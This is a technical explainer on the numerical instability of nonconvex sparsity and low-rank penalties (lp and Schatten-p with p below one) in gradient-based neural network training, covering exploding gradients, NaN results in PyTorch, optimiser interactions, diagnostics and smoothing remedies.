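# Numerical instability of nonconvex sparsity and low-rank penalties in gradient training

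## What the penalties are and why p below one is used

A sparsity penalty is an extra term in a training objective that favors solutions with many exact zeros over solutions with many small nonzero values. A low-rank penalty does the same for a matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches its inputs in different directions. Both penalties come from statistics and signal processing, where the goal is usually to explain data with as few variables as possible. Interpretability researchers use them to describe a neural network by a few active parts at a time, for instance in parameter decomposition (which splits the network's weights into components) and in sparse autoencoders (which rebuild its activations from a few features). Engineers use them to compress networks by finding weights they can delete and matrices they can store in a smaller form.

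### Training with a penalty

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training looks for parameters x that make the loss f(x) small, where the loss measures how badly the network fits the data. Gradient descent repeatedly computes the gradient, which is the list of the loss's slopes with respect to each parameter, and moves every parameter a short way against its slope. Software finds the slopes by automatic differentiation. Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues (2015) explain in *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning* that this technique treats a program as a chain of elementary operations with known derivatives and combines those derivatives by the chain rule. It therefore needs a usable derivative for each operation at the exact number that operation receives.

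Adding a penalty R(x) changes the objective to f(x) + λR(x), where the constant λ sets the trade-off between fit and simplicity. At every step, the gradient of R pulls each entry of x toward zero, while the gradient of f pulls it toward the value that best fits the data. The entries that are still nonzero at the end form the support, and a vector is sparse when its support is small. The entries in the support usually end up smaller in magnitude than they would without the penalty, which is called shrinkage. Ideally, a penalty finds the right support and causes little shrinkage.

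### The two penalties

The lp penalty of a vector is the sum of |x_i|^p over its entries. At p = 2 it is the sum of squares. At p = 1 it is the l1 penalty, known in regression as the LASSO. As p falls toward zero, every nonzero entry contributes an amount closer and closer to 1 while a zero entry still contributes nothing, so the sum tends to the number of nonzeros, which the literature calls the l0 "norm". Here are three vectors whose entries add up to one:

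| Power | (1, 0) | (0.9, 0.1) | (0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 2 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| p = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| p = 0.5 | 1 | 1.26 | 1.41 |
| p = 0.1 | 1 | 1.78 | 1.87 |
| p → 0 (count) | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Suppose the data require only that the two entries sum to one. Of the three vectors, the evenly spread one has the lowest squared penalty, all three have the same l1 penalty, and (1, 0) has the lowest penalty for any p below one.

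When p is below 1, the penalty comes from a quasi-norm. A norm measures length and must satisfy the triangle inequality, meaning that the length of a sum never exceeds the sum of the lengths. A quasi-norm satisfies this only up to a constant factor. The lp length is the p-th root of the penalty. With p = 0.5, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) each have length 1, but their sum (1, 1) has length (1 + 1)^2 = 4, which is twice the sum of their lengths. Training objectives normally use the penalty without the root.

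For matrices, the construction uses the singular value decomposition (SVD). Every matrix W can be written as U S V^T, where the columns of U and of V are perpendicular unit vectors and S is diagonal with nonnegative entries s_1 ≥ s_2 ≥ ..., the singular values. W maps a sphere of radius one to an ellipsoid, and the singular values are the half-lengths of its axes. The rank is the number of nonzero singular values. Recht, Fazel and Parrilo (2007) recall in *Guaranteed Minimum-Rank Solutions of Linear Matrix Equations via Nuclear Norm Minimization* that keeping the k largest singular values and zeroing the rest gives the best rank-k approximation of an m × n matrix, and that this approximation can be stored as k(m + n − k) numbers instead of mn. Cutting a 1000 × 1000 matrix to rank 50 therefore reduces a million numbers to 97,500.

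The Schatten-p penalty is the lp penalty applied to a matrix's singular values s_i, or the sum of s_i^p. At p = 1 it is the nuclear norm, also called the trace norm, and as p goes to zero it tends to the rank. The singular values of a diagonal matrix with nonnegative entries are its diagonal entries, so the table above also holds for the 2 × 2 matrices diag(1, 0), diag(0.9, 0.1) and diag(0.5, 0.5). As p falls, the smaller of two unequal nonzero singular values makes up more of the penalty. For example, diag(4, 0.01) has rank 2, and its penalty is 16.0001 at p = 2, 4.01 at p = 1, 2.1 at p = 0.5, and 2 in the limit as p goes to zero. The smaller singular value contributes about 0.25% of the penalty at p = 1, about 5% at p = 0.5, and half in the limit.

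A low-rank matrix need not be sparse. A 2 × 2 matrix with 0.5 in all four places has rank one, because its singular values are 1 and 0, but none of its entries is zero.

The limit also holds only for a fixed vector or matrix. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Analysis of Sparse Optimization*, give a vector of d entries all equal to exp(−1/p^2). It has d nonzeros at every p, yet its lp penalty, d·exp(−1/p), vanishes as p goes to zero. A low penalty value therefore doesn't prove that the support is small, and anyone who reports a small support has to state the threshold below which a value counts as zero.

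### What goes wrong at p = 1

The l1 and nuclear-norm penalties are popular because they are convex, meaning a straight line between any two points on the penalty's graph never passes below the graph. If f is also convex, every local minimum of the objective is a global one. Recht and colleagues write that the nuclear norm is the best convex approximation of the rank over matrices whose largest singular value is at most one.

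The trouble is shrinkage. Take one parameter for which the data alone would give a positive value t, and minimise ½(x − t)^2 + λ|x|^p. Wherever the minimum is nonzero, setting the derivative to zero gives x = t − λp·x^(p−1). At p = 1 the subtracted amount is λ whatever the size of x. At p = 0.5 it is λ/(2√x), which fades as x grows. (It also grows without bound as x approaches zero, and the numerical instability starts there.) With λ = 1 the minimisers are:

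| Value from the data alone | p = 1 | p = 0.5 | Count of nonzeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.61 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 2.70 | 3 |
| 10 | 9 | 9.84 | 10 |

So p = 0.5 removes a small value that l1 keeps, and it shrinks large values much less. Wen, Chu and colleagues (2018) prove in *A Survey on Nonconvex Regularization Based Sparse and Low-Rank Recovery* that when the data term is the squared distance to a given matrix, the minimiser keeps that matrix's singular vectors and applies the one-number rule to each singular value. The nuclear norm therefore subtracts the same λ from every singular value it does not set to zero.

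Adding a constant offset back afterwards, or refitting the surviving variables, does not fully correct for it, because the offset also distorts the choice of support. When the penalty shrinks a strong variable's coefficient, part of that variable's effect goes unexplained, and correlated variables enter the solution to make up the difference. Lowering λ reduces the shrinkage but also lets in more false variables.

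Zhang (2010), in *Nearly unbiased variable selection under minimax concave penalty*, tested how often the LASSO selects exactly the right variables in simulated regressions with 300 observations and 200 candidate variables. At a standard theoretical setting of λ, it did so in 45 of 100 runs when 10 variables mattered, in 9 when 20 did, and in none when 40 did. Zhang's own method, which uses a nonconvex penalty that stops shrinking large coefficients, succeeded in 77, 87 and 81 runs. With 40 relevant variables and λ tuned for correct selection, the LASSO still succeeded in only 1 run, compared with 83 for Zhang's method. The test was demanding for the LASSO because Zhang built the candidate variables from highly correlated groups.

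The l1 penalty can miss the sparsest answer even without noise. *Enhancing Sparsity by Reweighted L1 Minimization* (Candès, Wakin and Boyd, 2007) gives an example with three unknowns and two equations: 2a + b + c = 1 and a + b + 2c = 1. The sparsest solution is (0, 1, 0), with an l1 penalty of 1. But (1/3, 0, 1/3) also solves the equations, and its l1 penalty is only 2/3. At p = 0.5 the order reverses, because the second solution now has a penalty of 2/√3, or about 1.15. The two tie at p ≈ 0.63, so a power below one is not always low enough, and in this problem p = 0.8 would still give the wrong answer.

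### How far the advantage reaches

In theory, a small enough p can recover sparse signals exactly, but how small it must be depends on the problem. *Compressed Sensing Recovery via Nonconvex Shrinkage Penalties* (2015) cites a theorem that if no two different sparse signals produce the same linear measurements (the formal condition bounds how much the measurement matrix distorts the lengths of sparse vectors), then some p between zero and one, which depends on the matrix, recovers sufficiently sparse signals exactly. *Penalty Decomposition Methods for L0-Norm Minimization* (2010) shows that no p chosen in advance works for every problem. For any given p, it constructs a system that has both a solution with two nonzero entries and a solution with many small entries. The first has an lp penalty of 2 and the second a penalty of 1, so minimizing the penalty does not select the sparse solution.

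Similar results hold for matrices. *Performance Guarantees for Schatten-p Quasi-Norm Minimization in Recovery of Low-Rank Matrices* (2014) proves that globally minimizing the Schatten-p quasi-norm recovers low-rank matrices under a weaker sufficient condition than minimizing the nuclear norm does. *A Perturbation Inequality for the Schatten-p Quasi-Norm and Its Applications* (2012) reports that algorithms for Schatten-p minimization also generally recover matrices better in practice than those for nuclear norm minimization.

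*Global Minimizers of ℓp-Regularized Objectives Yield the Sparsest ReLU Neural Networks* (Nakhleh and Nowak, 2025) studies networks with one hidden layer that fit their training data exactly. The penalty applies to the product of each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights, raised to the power p. With one input variable and N data points, a minimiser for any p strictly between zero and one has at most N − 2 active neurons, whereas l1 minimisers can have arbitrarily many. For any number of inputs, the minimisers are the sparsest networks that fit the data if p is below a threshold, which again depends on the data. This is the most direct theoretical case for using such penalties on networks. Like the matrix guarantee, it concerns global minima, and it does not ensure that gradient descent will reach one.

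That gap arises because the lp penalty is nonconvex when p is below one. In the first table, at p = 0.5, the penalty is higher at (0.5, 0.5), the midpoint of (1, 0) and (0, 1), than at either end. A training run that starts near one end can settle there even if the other end fits the data better. In Wen and colleagues' sparse regressions with 256 unknowns and 100 observations, the accuracy of the nonconvex penalties varied heavily with the starting point. They recommend weighing the slower and less predictable optimisation against the likely gain, which they found to be small when the data are noisy or the true solution is not strictly sparse.

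In one of their experiments, the best value of p differed between two images reconstructed from incomplete measurements with a penalty on their wavelet coefficients. The first image was a synthetic test pattern with about 5.7% of its coefficients nonzero, and p = 0.1 worked best. The second was a magnetic resonance scan whose coefficients decreased gradually without reaching zero. For the scan, p = 0.7 worked best, but it improved only slightly on l1. A network whose weights are distributed like the scan's coefficients may gain just as little from using p below one.

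### Penalties with a bounded slope

A penalty can shrink large values less than l1 does without having an infinite slope at zero. In *Variable Selection via Nonconcave Penalized Likelihood and its Oracle Properties*, Fan and Li (2001) proposed that a penalty should leave large values nearly alone, set small ones exactly to zero, and give an estimate that varies continuously with the data. The l1 penalty fails the first condition, and powers below one fail the third. In the one-parameter problem above with p = 0.5, the minimiser is 0 until t reaches 1.5 and then jumps to 1, so a tiny change in the data can move the estimate from 0 to 1.

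They proposed the smoothly clipped absolute deviation penalty, or SCAD. Its slope is λ for values up to λ, the same as l1, then declines linearly to zero at aλ and stays there. The usual choice of a is 3.7. With λ = 1, SCAD turns a data value of 3 into 2.59 and leaves 10 unchanged. The slope of Zhang's minimax concave penalty (MCP), used in the simulations above, also starts at λ but declines immediately and reaches zero at γλ. MCP behaves like l1 when γ is large and like the count when γ is near zero, so varying γ covers much the same range as varying p. Xu and colleagues, who work on lp penalties for neural networks, regard SCAD and MCP as complements to the lp approach.

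Log penalties are the third family. Candès and colleagues use the sum of log(|x_i| + ε), where ε is a small positive constant. The slope at distance |x| from zero is 1/(|x| + ε), so the penalty pulls large values only weakly toward zero. At zero the slope is 1/ε, which is finite but can be made as large as desired by shrinking ε. A smaller ε brings the penalty closer to the count of nonzeros, but Candès and colleagues advise against a tiny ε because it makes their algorithm more likely to stop at a poor local minimum. They suggest a value slightly below the expected size of the nonzero entries.

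## How the gradient fails near zero, and how the failure shows

Unlike the log penalty, the lp penalty has no limit on its slope when p is below one. For any x other than zero, the derivative of |x|^p is

p · |x|^(p−1) · sign(x),

where sign(x) is 1 for positive x and −1 for negative x. The exponent p − 1 is negative, so the slope grows as x shrinks:

| Power | x = 0.01 | x = 0.0001 | x = 10^−8 |
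|---|---|---|---|
| p = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| p = 0.9 | 1.4 | 2.3 | 5.7 |
| p = 0.5 | 5 | 50 | 5,000 |
| p = 0.1 | 6.3 | 398 | 1.6 million |

Between the first column and the last, the slope grows about 250,000-fold at p = 0.1 but only quadruples at p = 0.9, so a training run at p = 0.9 may never show a problem. Training multiplies these slopes by λ, which delays the problem but doesn't prevent it.

The Schatten-p penalty has the same slope, p · s_i^(p−1), in each singular value s_i. Its gradient with respect to the matrix is the sum of these slopes, each multiplied by u_i v_i^T, where u_i and v_i are the matching columns of U and V. In 32-bit arithmetic, rounding usually gives a low-rank matrix whose largest singular value is 1 small singular values of around 10^−8 to 10^−7 where there should be zeros. At p = 0.1, each of these has a slope of between 200,000 and 1.6 million. Their singular vectors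 depend mostly on rounding error, so these very large gradients point in directions that have little to do with the data. *Attribution-based parameter decomposition for linear maps*, an online post about a form of parameter decomposition that favors low-rank components, warns of the exploding gradient and recommends adding a small constant inside the penalty. A method like this is meant to drive most singular values to zero, so the better it works, the more of them fall in the range where these large gradients occur.

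### Steps that jump across zero

The length of a gradient descent step is the slope times the learning rate. Near an ordinary smooth minimum, the steps get shorter because the slope shrinks, but with p below one, they get longer as a weight approaches zero.

Outmezguine and Levi (2024), in *Decoupled Weight Decay for Any p Norm*, demonstrate this with a single weight w and the loss ½(w − 1)^2 + |w|^p/p. The data term favors w = 1. Dividing the penalty by p makes its slope simply |w|^(p−1). With p = 0.6 and a learning rate of 0.1, each step replaces w by

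w − 0.1 · [(w − 1) + sign(w) · |w|^(−0.4)].

Zero is the only minimum here, because the total slope is above 0.8 for every positive w and negative for every negative w. In the paper's plot, the weight moves toward zero, overshoots, and then keeps jumping around it.

Without the data term, the step has length 0.1 · |w|^(−0.4). When |w| is below 0.1^(1/1.4), or about 0.19, the step is longer than |w|, so the weight overshoots zero and changes sign. When |w| is below 0.05^(1/1.4), or about 0.12, the step is longer than 2|w|, so the weight lands farther from zero than it started.

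A weight at exactly that second distance would alternate between 0.12 and −0.12 forever. Whether it can stay in that cycle depends on p. With learning rate α, the derivative of the update with respect to w is 1 + α(1 − p)|w|^(p−2). On the cycle, α|w|^(p−2) equals 2, so each step multiplies a small deviation from the cycle by 3 − 2p. For p between one and two, this factor's magnitude is below one, and the weight settles into regular alternation. For p below one, the factor exceeds one and deviations grow. At p = 0.6 it is 1.8, and the weight jumps irregularly.

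With the data term back in, a weight that starts at 0.2 goes through these values, rounded to two decimals: 0.09, −0.08, 0.30, 0.21, 0.10, −0.06, 0.34, 0.25, 0.15, 0.03, −0.30, −0.01, 0.81. The last jump is the largest because it starts closest to zero, at −0.007 before rounding. A step from one millionth would be about 25 long.

A smaller learning rate shrinks the region around zero where a step flips a weight's sign, but doesn't remove it. The region extends to a distance proportional to α^(1/(2−p)), so cutting the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.01 reduces that distance only from 0.19 to 0.04. Inside the region, a step can still be arbitrarily long. The usual rule for a safe learning rate requires a limit on how fast the gradient changes, and the lp penalty has none near zero. Plain gradient descent on the l1 penalty doesn't reach exact zero either, but its penalty step never exceeds αλ, so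 it can't move a weight far. Outmezguine and Levi's remedy, p-norm weight decay, replaces the added gradient with a separate shrinking step.

### What software returns at exactly zero

At x = 0 the derivative of |x|^p does not exist. The slope tends to plus infinity from the right and to minus infinity from the left. Exact zeros are common in practice, since networks often start with biases at zero and pruning sets weights to zero. Automatic differentiation still has to return something there, and what it returns depends on how the programmer wrote the penalty. In PyTorch, a widely used library for training neural networks, the results for p below one are:

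| How the code computes the penalty | Gradient at a zero entry |
|---|---|
| Power of x, where x cannot be negative | Infinity |
| Absolute value, then power | NaN |
| Built-in vector norm, older source code | NaN |
| Built-in vector norm, newer source code | 0 |
| Newer vector norm raised to the power p, with every entry zero | NaN |

NaN stands for "not a number", the result of undefined operations such as zero times infinity. The second row shows how it arises. PyTorch's source code computes the derivative of a power as p · x^(p−1), which is infinite at zero. This follows PyTorch's documented policy for functions that have a value but no derivative at some point, which is to use the limit of the derivative, even if it is infinite. The documentation gives the square root at zero as an example. The rule for the absolute value, which the code-comparison site SemanticDiff reproduces, multiplies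 the incoming gradient by the sign of x. At zero the sign is 0, so the infinite gradient is multiplied by 0 and the result is NaN.

A gradient of zero would have been defensible at x = 0, because |x|^p has its minimum there. But the software differentiates the power and the absolute value separately, so it doesn't account for the minimum of the combined function.

PyTorch implements the vector norm as a single operation, so its developers could choose the gradient of the whole function at zero. For p below one, the newer code has a branch that sets the gradient of each zero entry to 0. The older code lacks this branch, so a single zero entry produces NaN. *Norm cannot backpropagate for p<1*, a thread on the PyTorch forum, reports that the norm works at p = 1.5 but returns NaN in the backward pass when p is below one. PyTorch has handled such cases inconsistently. According to the thread *NaN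 gradient in torch.hypot*, the norm got a zero gradient at the zero vector in 2017, but `torch.hypot`, which computes the same length for two numbers, still returned NaN there.

The newer norm can also produce a NaN gradient. It takes the p-th root of the sum, so a programmer who wants the penalty has to raise the result to the power p. If the whole vector is zero, that power has an infinite derivative, and multiplying it by the norm's gradient gives NaN. This can happen when a penalty works as intended and sets an entire component to zero.

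Replacing bad values after taking the power does not help. In *Nan gradient despite masking*, another forum thread, a user selects the safe branch of a function and still gets NaN, because the software sends a zero gradient back through the unused branch, where it is multiplied by an infinite derivative. The replacement has to come first, so a safe version replaces each zero with 1, takes the power, and then sets the penalty for those entries to 0. Libraries other than PyTorch may behave differently, and a one-line test on the vector (0, 1) shows what a given installation does.

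Setting the penalty's gradient to 0 at zero prevents the NaN but not the jumping. Only the data gradient then acts on the entry, and it moves the entry off zero and into the region where the penalty is steep. In Outmezguine and Levi's example, a weight at 0 would go to 0.10, then −0.06, then 0.35.

### Zero as a local minimum

Even with exact arithmetic and tiny steps, an entry can stay at zero under the lp objective when a large value would fit the data better. Suppose the data loss f is smooth, so that moving an entry from 0 to h lowers f by at most C|h| for some constant C. The penalty rises by λ|h|^p, which exceeds C|h| whenever 0 < |h| < (λ/C)^(1/(1−p)). Every sufficiently small move away from zero therefore raises the objective, however large C is. With l1, by contrast, an entry can leave zero as soon as the slope of f there exceeds λ in magnitude.

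The objective ½(w − 10)^2 + |w|^0.5 is 50 at w = 0 and about 3.15 at its global minimum near w = 9.84. Between these points, it rises to a barrier of about 50.025 at w ≈ 0.0025. An algorithm that takes only small downhill steps can never cross this barrier, although it is tiny compared with the gain on the other side.

How much this matters depends on p. With λ = 0.01 and C = 1, the objective is higher than at zero for values up to 0.006 at p = 0.1 and up to 0.0001 at p = 0.5. At p = 0.9 the range extends only to 10^−20, so an ordinary training step would almost never land in it. An entry that is exactly zero is still at a local minimum, but the slightest noise moves it out of the range.

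The penalty's downward curvature also rules out very small nonzero values. Chen, Xu and Ye (2010), in *Lower Bound Theory of Nonzero Entries in Solutions of ℓ2-ℓp Minimization*, study the objective ‖Ax − b‖^2 + λ·Σ|x_i|^p, where A is a matrix of measurements and b the observed values. Along entry i, the data term has curvature 2‖a_i‖^2, where a_i is the i-th column of A. The penalty has curvature −λp(1 − p)|x_i|^(p−2). At a local minimum the two cannot sum to a negative number, so every nonzero entry satisfies

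|x_i| ≥ (λp(1 − p) / (2‖a_i‖^2))^(1/(2−p)).

For a column of length one and λ = 0.01, the bound is 0.017 at p = 0.1, 0.012 at p = 0.5 and 0.0009 at p = 0.9. It falls to zero at p = 1, which is why l1 solutions can contain arbitrarily small nonzero values. Chen and colleagues use the bound to decide which small entries of a numerical solution are really zero. It can also help in choosing the threshold above which entries are counted as part of the reported support. If training appears to have finished but many values lie between zero and the bound, those values have not converged.

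The same argument shows that the columns of A in the support are linearly independent. A local minimum therefore has no more nonzero entries than there are measurements, and each support has at most one local minimum. Different supports can have different local minima, so which entries reach zero early in training can determine the final answer.

*Iterative Reweighted Minimization Methods for $l_p$ Regularized Unconstrained Nonlinear Programming* (Lu, 2012) derives similar bounds for general data losses. *Lower Bounds of Nonzero Entries in Solutions* (Chen, Guo and colleagues) covers twice continuously differentiable losses with linear constraints, provided the curvature stays bounded over the local minima. Without constraints, the largest curvature of the data loss replaces 2‖a_i‖^2. This curvature is hard to obtain for a neural network, so the bound gives a rough scale at best. Networks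 with ReLU activations also have kinks where the second derivative does not exist.

A run that ends with every weight at zero may have reached the global minimum rather than become stuck. For the least-squares objective above, *Complexity of Unconstrained L_2-L_p Minimization* (2011) gives a value of λ beyond which the all-zero vector is the unique global minimum. With p = 0.5, columns of length at most one and ‖b‖ = 1, that value is about 1.7. Exceeding this value is sufficient but not necessary, so the collapse can begin at a smaller λ.

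### What Adam, clipping and half precision change

Most networks are trained with Adam, and few with plain gradient descent. Adam, as Xu and colleagues describe, divides each parameter's update by a running average of the size of its past gradients. When the penalty dominates a weight's gradient, the weight typically moves by about the learning rate at each step, whether the slope is 5 or 5 million. The violent jumps disappear, and the weight instead oscillates around zero at a distance on the order of the learning rate. Adam's averaging can increase or decrease that distance.

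This makes training look stable, but it also removes much of the difference between values of p. Near zero, p = 0.9 and p = 0.1 now push a weight about equally hard, though p still determines how small a weight must be before the penalty outweighs the data loss.

The hovering also distorts sparsity counts. Outmezguine and Levi count weights below 10^−13 as zero, which suits their method because it drives weights smoothly to zero. Weights hovering at 0.001 under Adam would all count as nonzero by that standard. If Adam handled the penalty gradient under Outmezguine and Levi's schedule, where the learning rate ends at a hundredth of its peak, the hovering weights would shrink with the learning rate. The number counted as zero at a threshold of 0.0001 could then go from almost none to almost all of them, with no change in the penalty.

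A large gradient also shrinks Adam's later steps. With the default settings, which Outmezguine and Levi use, a single gradient of 50 raises the divisor to about 1.6, and this increase takes more than a thousand steps to halve. A steady data gradient of 0.01, which would normally move the weight by about one learning rate per step, now moves it by less than 1% of that. A weight that has passed very close to zero can therefore barely respond to the data for a long time.

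Many training scripts also clip the gradient by its global norm, scaling every entry down by the same factor when the norm exceeds a limit. If the clipped gradient includes the penalty's gradient, a few tiny weights can shrink the data gradient for the whole network. Suppose the limit is 1, the data gradient has norm 1, and λ = 0.001. At p = 0.5, one weight at 10^−8 contributes a penalty gradient of 5, and clipping cuts the data gradient to about a fifth. A hundred such weights cut it to a fiftieth. At p = 0.1, a single one cuts it to less than a thousandth. The loss curve may then look stable only because the network has nearly stopped learning from the data.

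Adam's division would cancel a constant scaling factor, but this one changes from step to step with the smallest weights. Outmezguine and Levi clip at 1.0 in their language-model runs without this problem, because they apply their penalty after the optimiser's step, so it is never part of the clipped gradient. Clipping the penalty function itself is a different operation, which changes the objective.

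If the gradient vector contains an infinity, its norm is infinite and clipping's scaling factor is zero. Multiplying by zero turns every finite gradient into 0 and the infinite one into NaN. If the vector contains a NaN, the scaling factor is also NaN, and clipping spreads the NaN to every parameter in the network.

In half precision, the gradient can also overflow. The 16-bit format float16 cannot represent numbers above 65,504, and it rounds values smaller than about 3 × 10^−8 to zero. A weight of 10^−8 in the table at the start of this section would therefore be exactly zero in float16 and could produce a NaN. At p = 0.1, overflow begins at a much larger weight, once x falls below about 4.5 × 10^−6. PyTorch's rule for powers computes x^(p−1) before multiplying by the incoming gradient, which contains λ, so the result is already infinite and multiplying by a small λ does not make it finite.

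At p = 0.5, the power alone does not overflow in float16, but the gradient can overflow under loss scaling, which multiplies the loss by a large constant to keep small gradients from rounding to zero. With a constant of 1,024 and λ = 1, the gradient overflows for weights below about 0.00006. Computing the penalty in 32-bit numbers avoids these overflows. Using bfloat16, another 16-bit format, also helps because it covers nearly the same range as 32-bit numbers, though with less precision.

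### Signs to log

An ordinary loss curve can miss most of these problems. The following quantities are cheap to record, and all except the loss scale apply to any optimiser:

| Quantity | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Length of the penalty gradient and of the data gradient, recorded separately | The penalty's grows while the weights shrink, and a few entries supply most of it |
| Share of small weights that change sign between steps | It stays high late in training |
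| Number of entries below 0.01, 0.0001 and 10^−8, and exactly zero | The counts differ widely, with a cluster of values near the learning rate |
| Factor applied by global norm clipping | It falls as the weights become sparser |
| Infinite or NaN gradients, counted before clipping | They first appear together with exact zeros |
| Loss scale in half-precision training | The software keeps lowering it |
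| Data gradient at entries that stay at zero | It remains large, so the penalty may be holding useful entries at zero |

PyTorch's anomaly detection helps with the fifth row by identifying the operation that first returned NaN. In the forum thread about p below one, it identified the norm's backward function. It should run before clipping spreads the NaN.

Continuing training briefly at half the learning rate can help show whether small values are real. A settled value hardly moves, while one that hovers shrinks by roughly half under Adam. Under plain gradient descent at p = 0.6, the typical jumping distance falls to about 60% of its previous value.

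## Smoothing or clipping the penalty

Replacing |x|^p near zero with a function with bounded slope keeps the gradient finite. Smoothing adds a small constant ε inside the penalty, while clipping substitutes a constant or linear piece below a cutoff. Both change the objective near zero, where most entries of a sparse solution lie.

### Two formulas for smoothing

The two usual formulas are the root form, (x^2 + ε^2)^(p/2), and the shifted form, (|x| + ε)^p. Both equal ε^p at x = 0, where the lp penalty is zero, and both approach |x|^p when |x| is much larger than ε.

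The slope of the root form is p · x · (x^2 + ε^2)^(p/2−1). It is zero at x = 0, rises to a peak and then falls. Setting its derivative to zero gives ε^2 = (1 − p)x^2, so the peak is at x = ε/√(1 − p). At p = 0.5 and ε = 0.001, the peak is at x = 0.00141, where the slope is about 9.8. The curvature at zero is p · ε^(p−2), which is about 15,800 for the same values.

For positive x, the slope of the shifted form is p · (x + ε)^(p−1). It is largest just above zero, where it approaches p · ε^(p−1), about 15.8 for the same p and ε. Just below zero the slope is about −15.8, so the shifted form keeps a kink like that of l1, and its curvature at zero is undefined.

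With p = 0.5 and λ = 1, the numbers change with ε as follows:

| ε | Root form: largest slope | Root form: curvature at zero | Root form: highest stable learning rate | Shifted form: slope beside zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.98 | 15.8 | 0.13 | 1.6 |
| 0.01 | 3.1 | 500 | 0.004 | 5 |
| 0.001 | 9.8 | 15,800 | 0.00013 | 15.8 |
| 0.0001 | 31 | 500,000 | 0.000004 | 50 |

The penalty's curvature near zero limits the learning rate α. Close to zero, the penalty part of each gradient descent step multiplies the weight by 1 − αλ · (curvature). The weight settles only if this factor lies between −1 and 1, so α must stay below 2/(λ · curvature). This limit is inversely proportional to λ, and is 0.13 when λ = 0.001 and ε = 0.001. A run above the limit doesn't diverge, because no penalty step can be longer than αλ times the largest slope. With λ = 1, ε = 0.001 and a learning rate of 0.001, the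 weight keeps jumping across zero in steps of up to 0.0098, about ten times ε.

Chen (2012), in *Smoothing Methods for Nonsmooth, Nonconvex Minimization*, proves upper bounds of the same kind for a family of smoothed penalties that includes the root form. Up to constant factors, the bounds are ε^p for the error, ε^(p−1) for the slope, and ε^(p−2) for the curvature. Because curvature limits the stable learning rate, reducing ε tenfold at p = 0.5 cuts the error about threefold but the stable learning rate about 32-fold.

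Values of ε from other fields may therefore be too small for gradient descent. *Sparsity-based Correction of Exponential Artifacts* (Ding and Selesnick, 2015) replaces |x| with √(x^2 + ε) inside several sparsity penalties and sets ε to about 10^−10. This is equivalent to ε = 10^−5 in √(x^2 + ε^2). With p = 0.5 and λ = 1, gradient descent would then need a learning rate below about 10^−7. Ding and Selesnick avoid this limit by solving a system of linear equations at each step.

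Under Adam, if ε is far below the learning rate, a weight that hovers around zero spends most of its time outside the smoothed region. Smoothing then does little except prevent infinite and NaN gradients. In PyTorch, both forms return a gradient of 0 at zero because the power's derivative is now finite. In float16, however, the root form gives NaN at zero again if ε is below about 0.00017, because ε² rounds to zero.

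A third formula, which Chen attributes to Hintermüller and Wu, is a parabola for |x| up to ε and |x|^p plus a constant above that. Its slope above ε is exactly that of the lp penalty, so it leaves the shrinkage of large values unchanged. At x = 10ε with p = 0.5, the root form's slope is 0.7% too low and the shifted form's is 5% too low.

### Whether exact zeros survive

When x is well below ε, the root form is nearly ε^p + (p/2) · ε^(p−2) · x^2. This acts as ordinary weight decay, whose gradient shrinks in proportion to the weight. Any nonzero data slope g at zero therefore moves the minimum to about x = g/(λp · ε^(p−2)). With p = 0.5, ε = 0.001, λ = 0.01 and a data slope of 0.01, the weight settles at 0.00006, which counts as zero under a threshold of 0.0001 but not under one of 10^−8. Since this value also depends on ε, a sparsity count from the root form means little unless the threshold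 and ε are reported with it.

The root form also stops favoring sparse solutions when the entries are small. Suppose two nonnegative entries must add up to s, with p = 0.5. If s is 10ε, the total penalty is 4.17√ε with everything in one entry and 4.52√ε with an even split. The order reverses when s falls below about 4.6ε, and at s = ε the penalty is 2.19√ε for the single entry and 2.11√ε for the even split. An ε as large as the typical weight or singular value therefore spreads small effects over many entries, which is the opposite of what the user wanted. The shifted form gives the single entry a lower penalty at every size, although the difference is small below ε, where the form behaves almost like l1.

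Exact zeros remain minima of the shifted form as long as the slope of the data term stays below λp · ε^(p−1). As with l1, gradient descent won't reach them exactly without a proximal step.

With either formula, a large enough data slope can pull an entry away from zero, which cannot happen with the lp penalty itself. For p = 0.5, ε = 0.001 and λ = 1, the slope needed is 9.8 with the root form and 15.8 with the shifted form. Choosing ε therefore also sets how large the data slope must be before an entry can enter the support.

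### Very small powers

Lowering p changes the penalty's strength as well as its shape. Since |x|^p equals exp(p · log|x|), a very small p makes it nearly 1 + p · log|x|. The 1 is a constant that doesn't affect training, so what remains is a log penalty with weight λp. At a fixed λ, dividing p by ten then divides the penalty's pull by about ten:

| Power | Slope of \|x\|^p at x = 0.1 | Root form with ε = 0.001: extra cost of x = 1 over x = 0 |
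|---|---|---|
| p = 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.97 |
| p = 0.1 | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| p = 0.01 | 0.098 | 0.067 |
| p = 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.007 |

For a given |x| well below one, the slope is largest at p = 1/ln(1/|x|), which is 0.43 for |x| = 0.1 and 0.14 for |x| = 0.001. Any smaller p weakens the pull on values of that size.

As the last column shows, lowering p can move the smoothed penalty further from a count of nonzeros. A count would add 1 for every nonzero entry, but at p = 0.01 the smoothed penalty adds 0.067. For it to add 0.9, ε^p must fall to 0.1, which requires ε = 10^−10 at p = 0.1 and ε = 10^−100 at p = 0.01. The smallest positive number in 32-bit arithmetic is about 10^−45, so at p = 0.01 a smoothed lp penalty is in practice a log penalty with a small weight.

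This affects how to interpret the recommendation of p at or below 0.01 by Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2025) in *Low-Rank Implicit Neural Representation via Schatten-p Quasi-Norm and Jacobian Regularization*. They reconstruct images, videos and 3D shapes from incomplete or noisy data. Their model is a sum of up to 1,024 simple components, each a product of one vector per dimension, and small neural networks generate the vectors. They report that p < 1 consistently beat p = 1 on three tasks, and they credit optimisers such as Adam with handling the nonconvexity.

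The penalty they train raises the length of each vector to the power pD and averages the results over the D dimensions. This form avoids nonsmooth functions of the vectors only when pD is above one, though they write that it avoids them without stating this condition. With three dimensions and p = 0.01, the power is 0.03, and the slope again grows without bound as a vector shrinks to zero. At such a small power, their penalty is close to a constant plus p times the log of each component's size.

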